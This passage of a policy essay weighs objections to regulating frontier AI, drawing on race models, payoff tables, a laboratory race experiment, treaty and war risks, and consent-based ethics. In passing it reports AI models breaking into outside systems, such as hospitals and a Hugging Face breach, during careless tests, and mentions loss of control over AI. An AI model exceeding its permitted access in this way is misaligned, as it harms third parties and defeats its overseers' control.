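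These difficulties mostly concern agreements between countries. Within its own borders, a government can demand records, send auditors, protect employees who report violations and impose fines. Koonin's comparison with uranium enrichment therefore counts strongly against relying on an unverifiable treaty, but only weakly against a domestic duty to monitor tests. A domestic rule can still fail if the auditors are poor or the fines are small, but lawmakers can fix those faults without China's cooperation.

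### "If we don't, someone else will"

The futility objection also has a moral form, in which a developer says it does nothing wrong by building a dangerous model because someone else would build it anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, can take a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. If only the consequences matter, George should accept, but Williams thought this reasoning ignores the importance of George's own part in work he believes is wrong.

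Even someone who cares only about consequences should reject the excuse unless the replacement is nearly certain, just as harmful and no slower. Suppose that releasing a model would do 100 units of harm, and that there is an 80 per cent chance another company would release an equivalent one if the first held back. By holding back, the first company prevents 20 units of harm on average, plus whatever harm the delay prevents. It would also have to count its share of responsibility for what rivals do next if its release shows them that a method works or makes them hurry.

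The excuse that others will build the technology anyway fails when harms add up. If two companies run careless tests, their models may break into two different hospitals. The first company can't excuse its break-in by pointing to the second company's, because the first hospital would have been safe if the first company had taken more care.

The argument that others will build the technology anyway is weaker for a government than for a company. Suppose five companies could each build a dangerous model. Each can truthfully say that its refusal would change nothing because the other four will build the model anyway, yet together the five are the reason it exists. If all five are in one country, its government can stop them with a single law, leaving none to replace the others. If two are abroad, the government can still argue that those two may go ahead, but it has to show that they could build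 the model and would do as much harm as all five.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already gives states a duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to postpone action against irreversible harm. If they are right, a state can't excuse its inaction by pointing to another's. But they acknowledge that the principle's exact legal content is still disputed. A duty to act also would not show that any particular rule works.

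The excuse that others will build the technology anyway is most convincing when a company would do the work more safely than whoever replaced it, and some developers justify working at the frontier this way. They should be able to name the precautions that make them safer and show that they take them even when doing so slows them down. A law requiring the same precautions of every domestic competitor would then be a small burden on them, so the argument is no reason for them to oppose it.

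## Testing the claim that rules would make the danger worse

The most common version of the escalation objection is that binding rules would make regulated developers lose a race to unregulated ones. Testing and approval take time, so a developer outside the rules would reach a dangerous capability first. If that developer skips safety work or answers to a hostile government, the most powerful AI system in the world would be controlled by the people least likely to make it safe or use it well.

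Some people make this argument out of concern for safety. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" over China would let the United States use some of that lead for extra alignment work when AI became most dangerous. On this view, a rule that uses up the lead on paperwork leaves less time for caution when it matters most.

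In the break-even test, the objection is that d, the increase in harm from outside developers, is above the level at which the rule breaks even. Nobody can measure d directly, so the objection has to be judged by its premises.

### Abiri's three premises

Abiri calls the policy of giving up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if three claims are true, and he rejects all of them: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow development enough to matter, and that winning the race adds more security than rushing takes away.

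He cites the speed at which AI spreads as evidence against a lasting lead. The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. The cost of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, and training a model as good as GPT-3 cost about a tenth as much in 2022 as in 2020. Researchers also take their know-how with them when they change jobs.

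This is good evidence that rivals soon match any particular capability, but a leader can stay ahead even if others copy everything it builds. Epoch AI estimates that American developers have led by about seven months, on average, since 2023. The importance of that lead depends on whether anyone could do something decisive with it. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year's superiority brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defence.

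A short lead could also become more valuable if AI speeds up AI research, because the leader would then pull away faster. Rendall and his co-authors think the use of coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of this. Past rates of diffusion are a poor guide to what would happen if this acceleration went much further.

Fast diffusion also shortens the delay a country gains by slowing down alone, which Abiri does not discuss. Suppose a rival is seven months behind and can keep up its pace without copying. If the leading country stops its developers for a year, it delays a dangerous capability by about seven months, and for the other five months only the rival has it. Anyone who cites fast diffusion as a reason not to race should therefore expect only modest benefits from a unilateral pause. But diffusion also makes losing the lead less harmful, because the country that slowed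 down can copy the new leader, though this may be harder if the new leader keeps its models secret. Those who fear losing the race have to explain why the loser could not catch up.

Abiri's argument against the claim that regulation slows development relies partly on the environmental and financial rules whose mixed record is described above. He also cites drug approval. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in recent years. The reform made drug companies pay fees that fund reviewers, so the example supports giving regulators enough staff and fixed deadlines. But ten months is longer than the American lead in AI, so if each developer had to wait that long before its next training run, a single review would use up the whole lead.

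Abiri accepts that badly designed rules cause harmful drag. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which he says raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and burdened small banks the most. This concession is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that the trade-off between innovation and safety is "illusory".

His argument about security covers three periods. In the near term he worries mainly about disinformation, and he defends labels on AI-generated content, disclosure by online platforms and liability for them. These rules may be worthwhile, but they do little to slow the training of frontier models, so they don't test the race objection. In the medium term he fears that AI will help people make biological weapons, and that without rules nobody will screen models or check who can use them. In the long term he fears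 a system that nobody can control or recall.

His best point is that a country that gains a lead by neglecting security may not keep it in the long term, because a rival can steal the model and remove its safeguards. One of his examples is an "Orca-2025 incident", but the sources he cites for it concern Meta's Llama models and don't support it. The Llama leak of 2023 did happen, though, and the point doesn't depend on the other example. It is a reason to impose duties to protect model weights, which help a country keep its lead and also reduce misuse.

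Abiri also answers the claim that safety researchers need the newest models, so slowing development would slow safety work too. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to resume recombinant DNA research, which some of them had voluntarily paused, under containment rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Decades of research followed without a documented public health incident. This shows that risky research can continue under rules, but it is weaker evidence about a race, because the biologists were not competing for a military advantage or billions in revenue.

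Abiri refutes the claim that every safety rule endangers the country, but not the narrower claim that a particular rule could shorten an important lead by months.

### A model of two racing teams

Race models show how drag might increase danger. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published one of the best known in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). It works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1.
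2. Safety costs speed, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
3. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
4. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. The number e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can either accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it, or cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ. It will cut if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. So the leader can't choose more safety than Δ/e without losing the race.

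For example, let the capabilities be 0.7 and 0.4, and let e be 0.5. The lead is 0.3, so the leader chooses safety of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. Now suppose the paperwork required by a rule lowers the leader's capability by 0.1 and does nothing for safety. The lead shrinks to 0.2, the leader chooses safety of only 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises to 60 per cent, in line with the escalation objection.

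The result changes if the rule requires safety instead of paperwork, and the new result depends on whom the rule covers. The last three rows of the table add a legal minimum for s to the example.

| Rule | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 40% |
| Paperwork that costs the leader 0.1 | Leader | 60% |
| Minimum safety of 0.8 for the leader only | Follower | 50% |
| Minimum safety of 1 for the leader only | Follower | 30% |
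| Minimum safety of 0.8 for both teams | Leader | 0% |

If only the leader must meet a minimum safety level of 0.8, the follower wins by choosing safety just under 0.5. If the leader's minimum is 1, the follower still wins, but can do so with safety of almost 0.7, so a disaster is less likely than with no rule. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is for the follower to win. If both teams must meet a minimum of 0.8, the follower can't undercut the leader's safety by enough to win, and the leader can be completely safe and still win.

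The nearest rival therefore matters most, and for an American frontier developer that is usually another American company. Suppose the example also included a second domestic team with a capability of 0.6. Without a rule, the leader would be only 0.1 ahead and could maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster would be 80 per cent. If both domestic teams had to meet a minimum safety level of 0.6, the leader would have to worry only about the foreign team, which is 0.3 behind, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40 per cent. The benefit would be smaller if domestic teams minded losing to each other less than losing to a foreign team. But a national rule can make a race safer even when it does not cover the foreign team, as long as it is not so strict that the foreign team takes the lead.

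Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger. More surprisingly, letting teams know how close their rivals are can also increase it, because they then know how much safety they have to give up. This is a reason for disclosure laws to focus on safety measures and accidents rather than the capabilities of unreleased models.

The model relies on strong assumptions: that there is one winner, that the first system decides everything, and that every gain in safety reduces speed by the same amount. But some precautions, such as isolating tests, do little to slow development, and a rule that required only those would hardly affect the race.

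### When regulation helps and when it hurts

In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues modeled when a regulator should intervene in an AI race. In their model, developers who skip precautions move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains, and developers copy whichever strategy is more successful. Whether a regulator should intervene depends on the size of the risk and how long the race lasts.

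Suppose two developers are in a short race for a final prize so large that running costs hardly matter. Unsafe development is v times as fast as safe development but carries a probability p of a setback. If both developers are safe, each can expect half the prize. If both are unsafe, they finish v times as fast but keep the prize only with probability 1 − p. Unsafe development is then better for the pair if v(1 − p) > 1, or p < 1 − 1/v.

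The choice that is best for both developers together may not be the one that spreads. A safe developer expects 0.5 against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer expects v(1 − p) against a safe one and half of that against another unsafe one. If safe and unsafe rivals are equally common, a safe developer does better on average only if 0.5 > 1.5v(1 − p), which means p > 1 − 1/(3v).

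If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these formulas give three zones:

- When the risk of a setback is below 33 per cent, taking the risk is better for both developers, and a rule that forbids it makes them worse off.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, both would be better off safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway. This is where a rule helps.
- Above 78 per cent, developers choose safety without a rule.

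In a long race, income along the way matters more than the distant prize. Han and colleagues found that developers can then be more cautious than is best for them as a group, in which case a regulator would do better to encourage some risk-taking.

This is a respectable argument against regulating everything, but the thresholds count only what happens to the developers. If each setback also did the public harm worth ten times the prize, unsafe development would be worthwhile for society only if 1.5(1 − 11p) > 1, so the 33 per cent threshold would fall to about 3 per cent. Under this model, leaving developers alone may well be best when the risk is a harmless chatbot fault, but when the risk is a catastrophe, there is almost no range of risk levels in which a safety rule does harm.

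### Racing as a choice between countries

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) applies similar reasoning to states. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The paper starts with the payoffs a supporter of racing might assume and changes them step by step. Each row of the table shows the payoffs to one country.

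| Assumption | Neither races | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Two companies face the same problem if each would speed up once the other slowed down.

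The payoff for a mutual race then falls to 1 because AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, and making AI follow its users' intentions deals with only one of them. An obedient system could still help a dictator or provoke a war. Also, if development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

The next change, which matters most, lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. A country then no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back, and in the last row it loses by doing so. The lower payoff reflects Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubt that the winner would get a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else, which supporters of racing usually assume. A small lead may not be enough, catching up is often easier than pushing ahead, and a losing state could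 steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it.

But in every row, racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, because racing is then worth 1 or 2 and restraint is worth 0. The case for restraint therefore depends on what the rival is likely to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum advise against taking the numbers literally, but if we do, and q is the chance that the rival holds back, then in the last row restraint is worth 5q and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so restraint is better if q is above one third. In the first row, no value of q makes restraint better.

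If winning doesn't let a country dominate others, losing is less terrible, so the payoff to a country that holds back while its rival races should also rise above 0, where the paper leaves it. If it rose above 1, the payoff from a mutual race, restraint would be the better choice even against a rival certain to race. The same would follow if a mutual race were likely enough to end in human extinction, a possibility the paper raises in a footnote and sets aside. Racing is therefore rational mainly for someone who thinks that the winner will dominate the loser, that this would be worse than the dangers of a mutual race, and that the rival will probably race anyway.

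Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no full race to AGI was under way when they wrote. Governments invested relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved between countries, and many developers published their models. In October 2026, Rendall and his co-authors, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, still thought that China was not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. China might start if it concluded that the Americans were racing, so American officials who justify deregulation as a way to win could bring about the race they fear.

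The payoffs cover only two choices, though, and most laws lie between them. A country counts as racing in this model if speed is the main aim of its AI policy. A country with a disclosure law and strict security for model weights can still compete hard, so even someone who accepts the first row of payoffs has no reason to oppose such rules.

### What people did in a laboratory race

All these models make assumptions about how competitors behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested these assumptions with people in July 2026. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing with another to develop a technology.

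In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. An unsafe choice also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe choice. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of ending the game, so a game lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and players who tied shared them.

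Unsafe choices also put players at risk of losing everything, but only if they won or tied. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 per cent and multiplied it by the share of rounds in which a player had chosen unsafe development to get that player's actual risk. For example, under the 60 per cent maximum, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in six of nine rounds had a 40 per cent chance of losing everything.

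The researchers registered two hypotheses before the experiment, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured separately, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. They added the 10 per cent version later.

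If a player had just chosen safety and the race was level, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised by 80 to 90 per cent the odds that the player would choose unsafe development next. Of the other patterns examined, this was the most consistent.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen safety, being one step ahead reduced the odds of unsafe play by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. But this was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers found these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, so a repeat experiment is needed to confirm them. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that the patterns are associations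 and may not show that one player's choice caused the other's.

The most consistent pattern in this game was that players were more likely to choose safety after their opponent had done so. If that pattern is real, it counts partly against the escalation objection, which assumes that when a careful developer slows down, its rival will be at least as reckless as before. However, a rule that leaves one company behind might tempt it to take risks wherever the rule doesn't apply.

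The game differs greatly from a contest between OpenAI and Moonshot AI, or between the US and Chinese governments. The participants were individuals playing briefly against a stranger, whereas companies have boards, lawyers and customers, and governments have armies. In the game, an accident hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Every pair also competed under the same rules, so without a group that had no rival, the experiment can't show how much competition increased unsafe play. It does show that people who aren't especially fond of risk may cut corners when a rival does, which makes it plausible that managers would too. OpenAI's policy of relaxing its safeguards if a competitor releases a risky model is better evidence about companies because it comes from a company, but neither the policy nor the experiment gives a value for d.

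### Treaties and the chance of war

Unlike a domestic safety law, an international limit on AI development has to be enforced against other countries, and some people fear that enforcing it could start the conflict it was meant to prevent.

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race to superintelligence: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, or people may lose control of the technology. A race could lead to war in several ways. Armies would automate more of their decisions, leaving less time to think in a crisis. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A government might also attack early because it fears a rival is about to gain an overwhelming advantage.

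It is uncertain whether a government would attack a rival to stop its AI development. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed state over data centres that look harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and it might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory.

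In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed preventing a race through a system they call mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each state expects others to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence. The attackers would start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if companies learn to block sabotage and cyberattacks, bombing is the only option left. A state could also bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that a forbidden model was being trained there. They can't say whether this system or an uncontrolled race would carry the higher risk of nuclear war.

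They are more hopeful about treaties, and argue that limited inspections and penalties that both sides have agreed to are unlikely to lead to military escalation. But they also say that enforcement would have to be very strong, because the temptation to cheat would be great, and that few people have made concrete proposals for it. These claims are in tension, because limited penalties may not stop a country that expects to gain a decisive advantage, and harsher ones may lead to escalation.

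Arms-control rules have sometimes been followed by military attacks and sometimes not. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor, although Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, partly on the ground that it had broken its duty to disarm, but found no stockpiles of banned weapons. By contrast, under a 1987 treaty the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's bases. The treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating, but neither side attacked the other over it. In both attacks on Iraq, stronger states acted against a weaker one. The United States and China are closer to the American and Soviet case, since each could retaliate.

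A hypothetical example shows what a treaty's opponents and supporters each need to estimate. Suppose an uncontrolled race carries a 4 per cent chance of war, and a treaty cuts this to 1 per cent but may cause a serious dispute over compliance. If a fifth of such disputes end in war, the treaty reduces the overall risk as long as the chance of a dispute is below about 15 per cent. Good inspections help by making cheating harder and false accusations rarer.

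Rendall and colleagues say little about whether enforcement would cause conflict. They doubt that limits on capability could last as training becomes more efficient. They put more hope in sharing safety research, since no government wants its rival to lose control of an AI system. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing needs no enforcement, so it can hardly cause a war over compliance, but it does nothing to slow a race.

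### A jump when a pause ends

Opponents of pauses also argue that the progress a pause holds back may arrive all at once when it ends. While developers are stopped from training new frontier models, researchers keep improving algorithms and manufacturers keep making better chips. Developers can then combine these improvements in one very large step. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly expect deterrence to slow AI rather than stop it permanently, because gains in algorithms and hardware would accumulate.

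Suppose these gains triple the effective computation that the same budget can buy each year. Without a pause, developers train a model at the starting level, another at three times that level a year later, and a third at nine times that level after two years. With a two-year pause, they go straight from the first model to the third. The public avoids a year with the middle model but loses the chance to learn from its faults. Researchers get two years to study the first model, which may or may not prepare them for the third.

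The full jump is unlikely, because progress in algorithms depends partly on experience with large models, and chip makers invest less if their customers can't use the chips. Some of the delay would therefore be permanent. There is no direct evidence of how much, because no government has ever paused frontier training. OpenAI's 11-day pause and Anthropic's six-week delay were too short to provide any, and other companies carried on during them.

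A legislature can reduce the danger by lifting a limit in stages, so that developers have to train and test a model at three times the starting level before moving to nine times. The objection is serious for a pause that ends on a fixed date regardless of what anyone has learned, but it doesn't apply to testing, security or reporting duties that let training continue.

### Development in secret

Rules can also leave officials knowing less about dangerous work than before. If a law applies only when a company releases a model, the company can avoid the law by using the model internally, where outsiders can't see what goes wrong. If a law requires companies to report any danger they discover, a company may prefer not to look. In both cases, the rule could increase harm from the companies it covers as well as from those it doesn't.

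These are good reasons to change what triggers a duty. A law can cover internal use, as the reporting duty in Illinois does. It can also require monitoring as well as reporting, so that a company can't comply by remaining ignorant.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for a treaty. A government that has promised not to train very large models has a strong motive to hide any it does train, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme. Inspections can also expose trade and military secrets, so governments may refuse the access needed to detect cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hope that researchers can design checks that reveal little beyond whether a country is complying.

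But a race produces secrecy too. Developers who fear that competitors will copy their ideas stop publishing them, and governments that see AI as a weapon classify it. An opponent of regulation therefore has to show that a rule would increase concealment. A count of reported accidents can't settle this, because it would rise if companies reported more honestly and fall if they hid more. Surprise inspections and surveys of employees would give better evidence.

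### False reassurance from weak rules

A weak rule may make people feel safer than they are. Customers may stop checking a product that has passed an official test, and politicians may think they have dealt with the problem. Suppose a rule makes each use of a model 10 per cent less likely to end in an accident, but people trust the model more and use it for dangerous tasks 20 per cent more often. The expected number of accidents in those tasks rises by 8 per cent, since 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08.

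Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe how this could happen with military AI. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations have borrowed terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", and weakened their meaning. In engineering, a safety case is an argument that a system meets a threshold of acceptable risk. No public authority has agreed on such a threshold for AI, so a company can call a document a safety case even if it proves very little. They call the result a "veneer of safety".

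Khlaaf and Myers West take their model of good practice from nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that the risk of death from a nuclear plant should not exceed 1 in 10,000 per person per year, about the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought engineers should estimate risks, while elected representatives and the public decide which risks are acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now do both and use the race with China to justify accepting more risk, so that fear of the race itself lowers standards.

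This is a strong criticism of rules that require a safety document without saying how safe a system must be. It is weaker evidence that such rules increase harm, because it does not show that anyone took a greater risk after reading the document. Starr's threshold would also be hard to apply to frontier AI, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, as engineers can do for valve failures.

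The approval of the Boeing 737 MAX is a clearer case of false reassurance, since airlines and passengers relied on it. It suggests that the danger is greatest when a rule certifies something as safe. A law requiring a company's accidents to be made public does not certify safety, and it may make customers more careful. Legislators can also avoid making compliance with a weak rule a defence against lawsuits. Opponents who raise this objection should say whether they would prefer a stronger rule or none, because the objection by itself supports either.

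### Safer systems that fail later

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne suggest that safety measures could increase the danger even if they work. Their argument has three premises: AI will fail sooner or later, a more powerful system does more harm when it fails, and safety measures let developers build more powerful systems before the failure comes. Similarly, if a climber is certain to fall, better equipment lets her climb higher and so fall further.

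It is mathematically possible for safety measures to increase expected harm. Suppose the first generation of a technology would do 10 units of harm if it failed, each later generation would do 50 per cent more than the one before, and development stops at the first failure. If each generation has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the expected harm is 20 units. If safety measures cut that chance to 40 per cent, the expected harm rises to 40 units, because developers are more likely to reach the later, more dangerous generations.

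The result depends heavily on the premises. If people stopped after three generations whether or not anything had failed, the same safety measures would reduce expected harm from about 11.6 units to 10.8. If the measures also more than halved the harm from each failure, they would be worthwhile even without a stopping point. Isolating a test from the internet is a measure of this kind.

The premise that failure is inevitable is also doubtful if it means unrecoverable failure. AI models failed several times in 2026, but development didn't end, and OpenAI and AISI tightened their controls afterwards. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne could reply that they predict this, because companies fix small faults and then build more powerful models. Whether that makes the next failure worse depends on whether safety improves faster than power, and nobody has shown that it does.

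Even if all three premises are true, they are a reason to stop building more powerful systems, not to leave developers alone. Stopping would take limits on the pace of development, the kind of rule that opponents of regulation dislike most.

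## Who bears the costs of rules and of their absence

The break-even test adds up harm and cost across everyone, so its result is the same whether or not the people exposed to a risk also profit from it. With AI, these are often different people. If a company releases a model two months early, its owners and staff get most of the extra profit, while a hacker may use the model against people who have never heard of the company.

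In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the decision that caused it. The usual example is a factory whose smoke dirties its neighbours' washing. The Hugging Face breach also fits the definition, since OpenAI ran the tests for its own purposes and Hugging Face had to deal with the intruders. A company that considers only its own losses will take more risk than is good for society as a whole. Fines, safety duties and lawsuits can correct this by making the company bear more of the cost, although no company can pay in full for a catastrophe whose damage exceeds its assets.

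Developers don't keep all the benefits of AI either. Other researchers build on their work, and customers often pay much less than a product is worth to them. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since 1948. If AI is similar, slowing it down would mainly hurt the public.

But Nordhaus's estimate concerns the value of having an innovation at all, whereas much of the profit from speed comes from beating a rival. If a rival would release a similar model two months later, the public gains only two extra months of use from the earlier release, but the first company may gain customers for years, mostly at the rival's expense.

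### Who pays under a rule and without one

| Group | What a rule may cost them | What they risk without one |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers and their investors | Compliance work and delayed sales | Accidents, lawsuits and lost trust |
| Small firms | Fixed compliance costs, unless the rule exempts them | Attacks by hackers who use AI |
| Users | Higher prices and later products | Unsafe products |
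| Patients waiting for new treatments | A treatment that comes too late | An attack on their hospital, or a pandemic |
| Workers | Slower growth in pay | Losing their jobs sooner |
| Countries that import AI | Late access or none | Harm from companies they don't regulate |
| People who don't use AI | Very little | Misuse and accidents |
| Future people | A poorer world to start from | A catastrophe that harms them or prevents their existence |

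People who raise the cost objection focus on developers, small firms and users, and the better versions of their argument include patients. They usually leave out people harmed by a product they never bought. People who call rules unnecessary count the victims who can sue, but not those who never find out who harmed them. Those who raise the flexibility objection consider the people whom a badly drafted rule fails to protect and overlook those harmed while legislators wait for a better draft. Someone who argues that others will build the technology anyway tends to overlook the people at home whom a rule would still protect, such as Hugging Face's customers. People who warn of escalation consider the citizens of the country that might lose the race, but rarely anyone in a third country.

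Supporters' arguments for regulation have gaps too. Those who warn of catastrophe count everyone alive, and often future people, among those at risk, but they seldom mention patients whose treatment would come a year later because of regulation. Supporters also often cite job losses, which worry many people, but a duty to test models or protect their weights doesn't save jobs. Only slower AI development would help workers, and that help would be temporary.

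Countries that import AI are missing from most arguments on both sides. Kenyans have no vote on American AI policy, but an American approval law could keep a useful model from a hospital in Kenya, and an AI accident in the United States could shut that hospital down.

### A taxi driver who asks first

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the main wrong is that AI companies impose a risk on people without asking them. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines sitting in a taxi with two members of his family as a drawbridge begins to rise. The driver asks whether to try to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Writing before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman deciding whether to release it.

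Häggström thinks Altman has a stronger duty of restraint than the driver, for three reasons. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new model, the stakes from AI are vastly larger, and the driver at least asks permission.

Häggström is right about permission, but the other two differences could support either side. An unknown risk may be far below 1 per cent, and the benefits of AI could include many saved lives, whereas the taxi passengers gain only five minutes. GPT-5's release caused no catastrophe, but this is little evidence that it was justified, because a driver who makes the jump hasn't shown that it was safe. Häggström puts the overall risk from AI in double-digit percentages. Many people would dispute that, and he replies that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

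The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of human extinction that a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI, and put his own at 2 per cent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49 per cent (0.98³⁵). A law that approves models one at a time would therefore need a much lower limit on the risk from each.

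One reply is that almost every activity imposes some risk on others. Häggström accepts this, noting that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in disaster. The size of the risk therefore matters, but so does the relationship between the people involved. We accept the danger from other people's driving partly because the law requires drivers to be licensed and insured and to obey speed limits, and because we impose a similar danger on them, whereas hardly anyone imposes a risk on OpenAI comparable to the one it imposes on others.

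Häggström wants democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know about it. Individual consent, which lets a patient refuse an operation, can't work here because almost no large project could go ahead if each of 8 billion people had a veto. Amodei also writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and gives this as a reason to slow down. Karpf agrees that the pace is a public matter but objects to letting company heads design the system that would control it.

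The American midterm elections of November 2026 came closer to what Häggström wants. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But people can oppose a local data centre because of its noise or effect on electricity bills without having any view on frontier safety. Americans are also only about 4 per cent of the world's population, so even a perfect American vote would not secure the consent of most people at risk.

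### Justifying a policy to each person

Contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it can't be justified to each person it affects, offers a way to judge a risk without giving everyone a veto. In the best-known version, from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it. People can object only on their own behalf, so a million small complaints can't be combined into one large one.

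Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an essay on where to give to charity, explains this with Scanlon's example of a technician trapped against live wires during the World Cup final. Freeing him means interrupting the broadcast for ten minutes. Scanlon thinks we must free him however many millions are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable to his pain.

Contractualists can still accept some deadly risks. In the version Rethink Priorities prefers, the strength of a person's claim depends on how much an act changes their prospects, judged before the outcome is known. A mass vaccination programme that kills a few people is justifiable to each of them if the vaccine was more likely to help than harm them when they received it.

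An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from adding everything up. A company wants to release a model a year earlier than a proposed rule would allow. Each expected death counts as a loss of $10 million.

| Group | People | Effect on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners and staff | 10,000 | Gain of $100,000 | +$1 billion |
| Users | 50 million | Gain of $60 | +$3 billion |
| Patients in hospitals that hackers could attack with the model | 2,000 | 10 per cent chance of death | −$2 billion |

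The early release has a net benefit of $2 billion, so the rule fails the break-even test. But a patient could reasonably reject the release, because a 10 per cent chance of death is far worse than any harm the rule would cause anyone else.

Now suppose the same 200 expected deaths are spread evenly over the 50 million users. Each user gains $60 and faces a 1 in 250,000 chance of death, which counts as a $40 loss. The total loss is still $2 billion, but every user can now expect to benefit, so the company could justify the release to each of them.

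In the first case, the winners could pay each patient $1 million and still be $2 billion better off. Economists sometimes treat that possibility as enough to justify a policy. A patient might reasonably ask whether anyone will actually pay, and whether patients are allowed to refuse both the money and the risk. There may also be a better rule. If the hospitals could fix the flaw in a month, making the company wait that long would cost about $330 million and prevent the whole $2 billion of harm. Someone who cares only about totals should prefer that rule too, but is less likely to look for it if they don't ask who gets hurt.

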